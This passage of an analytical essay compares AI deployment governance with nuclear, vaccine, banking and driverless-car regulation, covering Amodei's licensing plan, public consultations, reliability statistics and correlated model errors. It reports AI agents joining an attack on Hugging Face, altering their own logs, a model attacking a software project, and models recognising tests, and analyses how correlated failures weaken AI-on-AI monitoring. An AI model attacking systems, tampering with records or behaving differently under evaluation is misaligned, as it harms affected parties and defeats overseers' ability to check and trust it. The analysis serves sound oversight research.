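*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, includes Illinois among the states with such laws and defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change seems a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it is a weaker argument against a power to stop a model, which a legislature could grant without specifying any technical test.

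### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes letting the government block frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton (2026) describes the proposal in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would then examine the model for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block internal training and use as well as release.

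The plan would also bar a much more capable model from helping to build its successors until a waiting period had passed, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already imposes a wait on itself, but only of 14 days, and a company that waits alone loses ground to competitors that don't. The shorter wait illustrates Amodei's own argument for legislation, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

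This proposal would correct the main weaknesses of METR's investigation at OpenAI, in which the company chose the dates and could exclude questions. It would also have covered the July test. The public's role would be indirect, since voters elect the legislators who write the law and an agency applies it. Much would depend on how the law defined an unacceptable risk, which is a question of values that evaluators have no special right to settle.

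Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Legislators would have to decide who could use the process. If a developer could appeal a refusal but nobody else could appeal an approval, the agency would risk a lawsuit only by refusing, so it would gradually become more inclined to approve.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture." According to VandeHei and Allen, he objects that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and paperwork, but a business with many small custom models cannot. This objection concerns competition more than regulatory capture in the usual sense, of which Japan's nuclear regulators before 2011 are an example.

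The cost argument is sound but incomplete. A $5 million review would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion a year, and half the revenue of one earning $10 million. But Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, and a law could exempt smaller developers, as California already does from its heaviest duties. An exemption has its own risk, since safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. New York's original bill covered models trained to imitate larger ones, but the final law does not.

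Worry about regulatory capture in the usual sense is better justified. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks the president is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's conduct gives that warning some support. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded in December that a leaked Anthropic text for a federal law went too far in overriding state laws. He now says that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed. He also denies that the company had given up on stricter regulation.

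An interested party can still propose a good rule, and Anthropic's would let the government stop the company's own models. The public can judge the rule by the powers it would give officials. People should be more suspicious of details such as who licenses the testers, who pays them, and whether they may later work for the company.

For now the plan has no legal force. In late September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto any regulation they pass.

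### Consultations run by AI companies

Companies have also asked the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. Anthropic merged duplicates, slightly reworded the principles and trained a research model on them. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model gave less biased answers in some areas than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles.

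The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, had little effect on the product. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) found that one of the public's clauses was used to train a model that Anthropic released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the model should behave. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with advice from a few outside experts and from Claude.

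OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program, also from 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. The teams produced prototypes, but OpenAI did not give the public any decision about a model. Landemore, a political theorist who advised the program, says it never grew to match OpenAI's reach.

Ovadya and colleagues devised a scale, the Democracy Levels, for rating such exercises by how much power the company gives up. They modeled it on the levels of automation for driverless cars, where control also passes from one party to another. Their own example concerns rules on how AI may persuade people, but the scale applies just as well to the release of a new model:

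| Level | What the public process does | What this would mean for a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect by default | The panel's rules apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company cannot veto the rules if they are feasible |
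| 4 | Starts automatically | Every planned release triggers a binding process |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies that check one another also decide when and how to hold these processes |

Ovadya and colleagues put Collective Constitutional AI at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. Meta's Community Forums on AI, which convened representative groups from several countries, are also at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public. A high level therefore does not make a process democratic. Ovadya and colleagues separately assess whether the participants are representative and well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation.

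The usual criticism is that the company keeps the power, and at level 1 this is true. The company decides whether to ask the public, what to ask and what to do with the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also asked how a model should behave, not whether to release one, so the participants could not have stopped a release.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that companies know more about their systems than governments do and can act faster. They add that governments could later adopt methods tested in industry, and warn that binding a company to the result of a badly run process could do harm. These are good reasons to run consultations, but they do not justify treating a consultation as permission to deploy. A company that runs an excellent consultation still learns only which values people want a model to have. Alignment concerns whether the model has acquired those values, and participants would be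 no better placed than anyone else to check that, even if they had written every word of the model's constitution.

### Citizens' assemblies and public councils

Organizers of a citizens' assembly invite people at random, so that neither politicians nor volunteers decide who takes part. They balance the group by age, sex, region and other characteristics, and give it weeks or months to hear experts and debate before it makes recommendations. Ireland has used assemblies on constitutional questions, and France has used one on climate policy.

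Landemore would prefer a global assembly on AI but doubts that there is time, so she proposes three stages:

1. AI models would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. Participants would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries and regions would hold their own assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the text.

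In the first stage, models that outsiders cannot check would summarize what outsiders think about such models. Landemore acknowledges that the companies' users may not represent humanity, and cites a comparison by The Economist in which 25 leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. Using several models to challenge one another's output would leave a record for critics to examine, but a few companies would still control all the models. This is her reason for having people revise the draft, and it seems a good one.

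Courts could not enforce the resulting constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which gives critics a standard to judge them by. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. The constitution could influence companies over decades, but it would not stop an imminent release.

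In June 2026 Frazier proposed a People's AI Constitution Council. A legislature could create a standing public council, with members chosen by lot, and require its consent before the riskiest deployments. The council would have its own technical staff and the right to demand a company's records. It would be level 4 on the Democracy Levels, and would resemble the citizens' board with power to close a nuclear plant that Slovic's students rated highly.

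The council's size would matter. If 60 percent of the public opposed a release, twelve people chosen at random would have a majority against it about 67 percent of the time, and a hundred people would about 97 percent of the time. If only 52 percent were opposed, the group of a hundred would have a majority against it about 62 percent of the time. A large council can therefore represent a public with a clear view, but on a close question the outcome depends a good deal on who is chosen. That may be tolerable, because members are supposed to change their minds as they learn more. Many people also decline the invitation, and those who accept may care more about AI.

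Opponents can object that voters can neither elect nor remove the members. Supporters can reply that an elected legislature would set up the council, define its powers and be able to abolish it, much as it does with juries. But a council has less protection than a jury from outside pressure, because its members would serve for longer, their decisions could be worth billions of dollars, and a company could learn their names. Short terms and strict limits on private contact would help, though members would then know less when they decide.

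Such a council could not examine every model either, because new versions appear every few months and even a sound audit can go out of date within weeks. It would be more useful for deciding in advance which uses need consent, how much risk is acceptable and who must pay for harm. An agency could then apply those decisions to each model, and the council could review how well the agency applied them.

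### Objections to all of these proposals

A deployment decision depends on how likely the model is to be aligned and on how bad misalignment would be compared with the benefits. In the earlier calculation, 86 percent confidence that a model was aligned was enough when the loss from misalignment would be four times the gain from alignment, but not when it would be nine times the gain. Evaluators can estimate the probability of alignment, and giving voters or randomly chosen citizens a say does not make them better judges of the technical evidence. But the people who would suffer the loss should have some say in how bad it would be compared with the benefits.

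Laypeople can handle a fair amount of technical evidence when they have the time. The jury in the Cutter case had to weigh evidence about how vaccine makers killed the polio virus. A council would need similar help from experts on both sides, and it should not let the developer choose them all. If nobody independent can estimate the risk, a vote can still authorize deployment, but it cannot provide that estimate or reduce the risk, even if the vote is unanimous.

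It is harder to give people in other countries a say. An American law, referendum or council would give no vote to the other 96 percent or so of the world's population, even on models that affect them. The European Union can keep a product off its own market, but that would not stop an agent that escaped from a test in California from attacking a European server. Landemore's global assembly would give everyone a voice but no veto. A treaty could provide a veto, at least for governments. VandeHei and Allen report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Until such a pact exists, a national decision can be legitimate for a country's own citizens and still impose a risk on everyone else.

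Delay also does harm, especially if AI speeds up medical research as Amodei hopes. The value of a delay depends on what people learn from it. Suppose an aligned model would deliver its benefits evenly over five years, a misaligned one would do harm four times as large as those benefits, and outsiders are 86 percent confident that the model is aligned. A three-month wait gives up a twentieth of the benefits if the model is aligned, an average loss of 0.86 × 0.05, or about 4 percent of the total benefits. Without further checks, the expected harm from misalignment is 0.14 × 4, or 56 percent of the total benefits. So the wait is worthwhile if testers use it to catch more than about 8 percent of misaligned models, assuming they do not reject any aligned ones. The wait is a pure loss if testers would catch none because the model detects every test, or if the time goes to a public consultation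 that cannot change the decision.

Finally, a rival may not wait. A law that binds every developer largely solves this problem within one country, and Amodei argues for legislation partly because a single company's defection could endanger everyone. The problem is more serious between countries. A country with a six-month lead can wait three months once and stay ahead, but if it waits before each new generation of models and its rival never does, it will soon lose its lead. Amodei proposes slowing China down as well, by blocking its access to advanced chips and foreign data centers and by protecting American companies' models from theft and imitation. That might allow several waits, but not an unlimited number.

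The argument from rivalry also assumes that the leading country's own model is safe. Deploying a misaligned model first is no advantage. Ovadya and colleagues add that people want democracies to stay ahead to protect democratic values, so it would be strange to protect those values by giving the public no say. This does not answer someone who expects to lose the race. But while a short lead may be a reason to decide quickly or negotiate with the rival, it is a much weaker reason to leave the decision to the company.

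## What the cases share and where AI differs

Most of the proposals for AI borrow from older industries, which already have licenses, resident inspectors and regulators that can withdraw a product. The table compares the five cases with the five conditions for reasonable acceptance.

| Case | Relevant safety record | Checkers with no stake | Enough access | Power to stop | Disclosure and compensation |
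|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Japan since 2012 | Long, but untested by another 2011 | Yes at national level | Wide powers, but missed the Hamaoka fraud | Strong | Slow disclosure, unsettled compensation rules |
| Polio and dengue vaccines | Large trials with serious gaps | Makers did much of the checking | Poor before the failures | Used promptly, but too late for dengue | Quick disclosure, uneven compensation |
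| American banks | Good for insured deposits | Supervisors yes, rating agencies no | Very good, but poorly used | Strong, but late at Silicon Valley Bank | Secret findings, full payment of insured losses |
| Driverless cars | Good on city streets, thin on freeways and deaths | Some | Depends on companies' reports | Strong | Cruise hid the worst fact but paid the victim |
| OpenAI incident | Poor, and hidden from outsiders | No financial stake, but needed OpenAI's goodwill | Good for one week, poor for the main model | None in advance | Fast admission, details in stages, technical help |

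The five cases suggest some patterns, each with exceptions. They cannot establish a general law, especially since most are famous because something went wrong.

### Patterns and exceptions

Officials often punished concealment more heavily than the failure itself. Cruise's fines were all for its reporting, and Chubu Electric lost its restart applications and its top executives over false data that injured nobody. It is less clear that concealment also damaged public trust more. Experiments suggest that it does, but the vaccine cases don't fit. Most Americans went on vaccinating their children even though Cutter had kept quiet about its faulty batches, while confidence in vaccines collapsed after Sanofi itself disclosed the problem with Dengvaxia.

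New checking bodies usually gave people better grounds for trust, but trust did not always follow. The 2009 stress test gave investors new information about banks without making the public more confident in them. In Japan, distrust of nuclear power began to fall only about five years after the new regulator started work. The polio vaccine is the best example of success, since fear faded within months of stricter testing and national surveillance. Supervision did not provide better grounds for trust in Silicon Valley Bank, because supervisors found serious weaknesses and did not get them fixed.

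The power to halt a deployment worked best when problems appeared early, as they did with Cutter's vaccine and Waymo's freeway driving. Halting Dengvaxia came too late for the children who had already received it. Companies also had more to fear from being stopped than from being fined, as Cruise's suspension showed.

Public acceptance often returned, or lasted, without trust. Most Japanese came to favor restarting reactors when energy prices rose, and Americans keep insured deposits in banks they have little confidence in. The polio vaccine is again an exception, because most parents never lost faith in it. Ireland's banks are another, because public confidence in them recovered.

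### Where AI is harder to judge

Reactors run for decades, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so much of the available record concerns models no longer on offer. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of a record still counts when a driverless car with unchanged software moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In its example, an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only as much as about 120 summer ones. The method is deliberately pessimistic, but replacing an AI model is a much bigger change than moving from winter to summer driving.

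*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the old system's record can mislead even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a fault that makes it fail in one task out of ten, and otherwise it never fails. A hundred tests without a failure would cut that chance to about three in a million. If an update makes the fault, where it exists, cause a failure in only one task out of a hundred, a hundred clean tests would still leave a 4 percent chance that the fault is there. The update improves the system but makes any fault harder to find. AI differs strongly from reactors in this respect, but less from driverless cars, whose software also changes.

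Evaluation awareness is potentially more serious because it weakens testing, the main substitute for a long record. Chubu chose which simulations to submit, but a batch of vaccine cannot behave better because an inspector is watching, as an AI model might. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that tests predict a program's reliability only if they are statistically representative of its real use. A test may not be representative once the model recognizes it. Cheaper computing now allows far more simulated testing, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, warn that doubts about the test setup then limit what anyone can conclude. How much evaluation awareness matters in practice is uncertain, since some models have behaved worse in tests than in real use.

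Copies of one model can also fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small model bet on the answers to questions. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of r, the group is worth roughly this many independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty were worth hardly more. The correlation between models from different families was about 0.40, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2.

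Using models from several companies helps, but less than one might hope, because the models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, and a model used to grade others tended to overrate weaker models because it made some of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although some of the answers may have been in their training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring diversity by comparing how models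 behave, since counting the companies that made them can overstate it.

Reactors of the same design also share faults, and the agencies that rated mortgage securities all relied on similar assumptions. AI differs mainly in how many kinds of work one model can do at once and how fast a fault could affect all of them. The evidence is indirect because these studies measured wrong answers rather than misconduct. In July 2026, about 500 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents on the message board did not join the attack, even though nearly all ran on the same model.

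How much irreversible harm matters depends on what a system can do, since money can make up for most ordinary mistakes. Even after Fukushima, Japan's government was able to pay compensation and rewrite its rules. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, there might be nobody able to do either. No such loss of control has happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is. But for a system that could cause one, the possibility of irreversible harm matters more than the other differences, because two of the five conditions assume that people can still stop the system and repair the damage.

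The inability to opt out is the weakest of these differences, since pedestrians cannot opt out of robotaxis and a reactor's neighbors can opt out only by moving. But Niigata could identify and survey the people living near its plant. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that its test would put Hugging Face at risk, so even a company that wanted the consent of the people affected would not have known whom to ask.

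### How much an operating record can prove

Suppose a society will accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of grave failure, such as an AI system causing mass deaths, for each model-year, meaning one model in service for one year. This is not a strict standard, because with 20 models in service it would allow a grave failure about every 50 years on average. Yet by the 3/n rule used for driverless cars, it would take about 3,000 model-years without a grave failure, or 150 years with 20 models, to show from the record alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk was below this level.

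Littlewood and Strigini get a result of similar size by a different method. They consider an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for a time T without failing. On their assumptions, its probability of running for a further time t without failing is T / (T + t). After one year without failure, there is a 50 percent chance of another. To be 99.9 percent confident about the next year, the observer would need 999 years without failure.

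Aviation faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a control system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would take more than a million years of testing with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

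An AI service can run many more copies than that, which gives more evidence about ordinary faults. If 1.2 billion users each gave a model one task and nothing went wrong, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 400 million tasks. But this assumes that someone would notice every failure and that the tasks are a fair sample of the situations that matter. A model that would misuse control of a power grid might show no sign of it while writing essays and recipes. For that kind of fault, n is the number of times the model has had such control, which more ordinary users do not increase.

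### Evidence beyond the record

A developer's history with earlier models provides some further evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses and we know nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight aligned models in a row would therefore give 90 percent confidence in the ninth, but 99.9 percent confidence would take 998 aligned models in a row. Both figures assume that the next model is similar to the earlier ones and that outsiders could tell that each earlier model was aligned.

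Mathematical proof avoids the long wait, but it applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this description may not match reality. Alignment would be very hard to describe formally enough to prove that a model has it. Proof is more promising for the simpler software around a model, for example to show that an agent cannot spend more than a set amount.

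Engineers have also tried having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If three versions failed independently, each once in a million runs, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. Engineers also cannot simply measure the rate of joint failures, because confirming that it is low enough would take as long as testing the whole system.

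The same problem arises when one AI monitors another. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and its monitor misses 1 percent of harmful actions. Then one harmful action gets through per 100,000 tasks. If whatever misleads the agent also tends to mislead the monitor, so that the monitor misses half of the harmful actions, one gets through per 2,000 tasks. The monitor still halves the harm, but a regulator that assumed the two fail independently would underestimate the remaining risk fiftyfold.

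Aviation regulators nevertheless approve software that nobody could test for long enough. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an explanation. Let p be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability that it completes n flights without failing is:

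p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

If p is the probability that an aircraft's software has no dangerous fault, the probability that such a fault never causes an accident is at least p, however many flights there are. If reviews of the requirements, design and code make a regulator 99 percent confident that there is no dangerous fault, the regulator can be at least 99 percent confident that none will cause an accident during the whole life of that type of aircraft. There is no comparable way to estimate p for AI. Reviewers cannot read a model's weights as they read ordinary code, and interpretability research does not yet provide an adequate replacement.

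The most useful advice for AI may be to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged them to add separate protections. A spending cap on an AI agent works similarly if a simple, separate program enforces it. Such limits are harder to apply when an agent is useful because it can act freely. Littlewood and Strigini also consider setting a less strict requirement, at least at first, when nobody can show that a system meets a very strict one. They argue that this should be a social and political decision about acceptable risk, made without overstating the technical evidence.

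### Where AI is easier to check

Some features of AI make checking easier than in the earlier cases. A developer can give examiners an exact copy of a model, whereas a utility cannot give inspectors a second reactor to experiment on. Examiners can run the copy thousands of times, repeating the same situation with one detail changed. AISI replayed the test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a software project. This is a major advantage, but examiners still need the developer's permission or a legal right of access. METR never got to run the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Copying a model also does not make it any less able to recognize a test.

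Developers can also record everything an agent does, but the records need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that decides whether a driverless car needs to intervene to avoid danger. A log might show that four of 50,000 decisions were wrong, but not whether the car braked needlessly or failed to brake when it should have. Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when analysts try to be cautious. They also note that a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. With a full log and a copy of the model, examiners could replay an AI agent's decision in a simulation. This advantage depends on preventing agents from tampering with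 the logs, since some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records.

Release can also proceed in stages. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further use a trial without failures can justify. If there is an 82 percent chance that a system has no dangerous fault, a clean trial gives at least 95 percent confidence that the same amount of further use will be free of failures. To have that confidence about five times as much further use, the initial chance must be about 92 percent. Their method assumes that the system and its environment stay the same, and it cannot yet be used to calculate how much confidence should remain after a failure.

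The amount of use matters more than the length of the trial. A month-long trial with 10,000 users produces as much use as 100 million similar users would in about four minutes. Car companies have to build more cars before they can expand, but an AI company can open a model to millions of people almost at once. Staged release therefore protects the public only if the developer, or a regulator, keeps the stages small enough that each provides useful evidence about the next. The earliest users and the people around them also bear a risk on everyone else's behalf.

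Finally, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can quickly cut off every user, whereas nobody could reverse a child's vaccination with Dengvaxia. The power to stop a deployment is therefore more valuable for AI than for vaccines, provided someone notices the harm in time. It is much less effective if the developer has published the weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model. It also becomes harder to use once institutions, such as a benefits agency, depend on the model.
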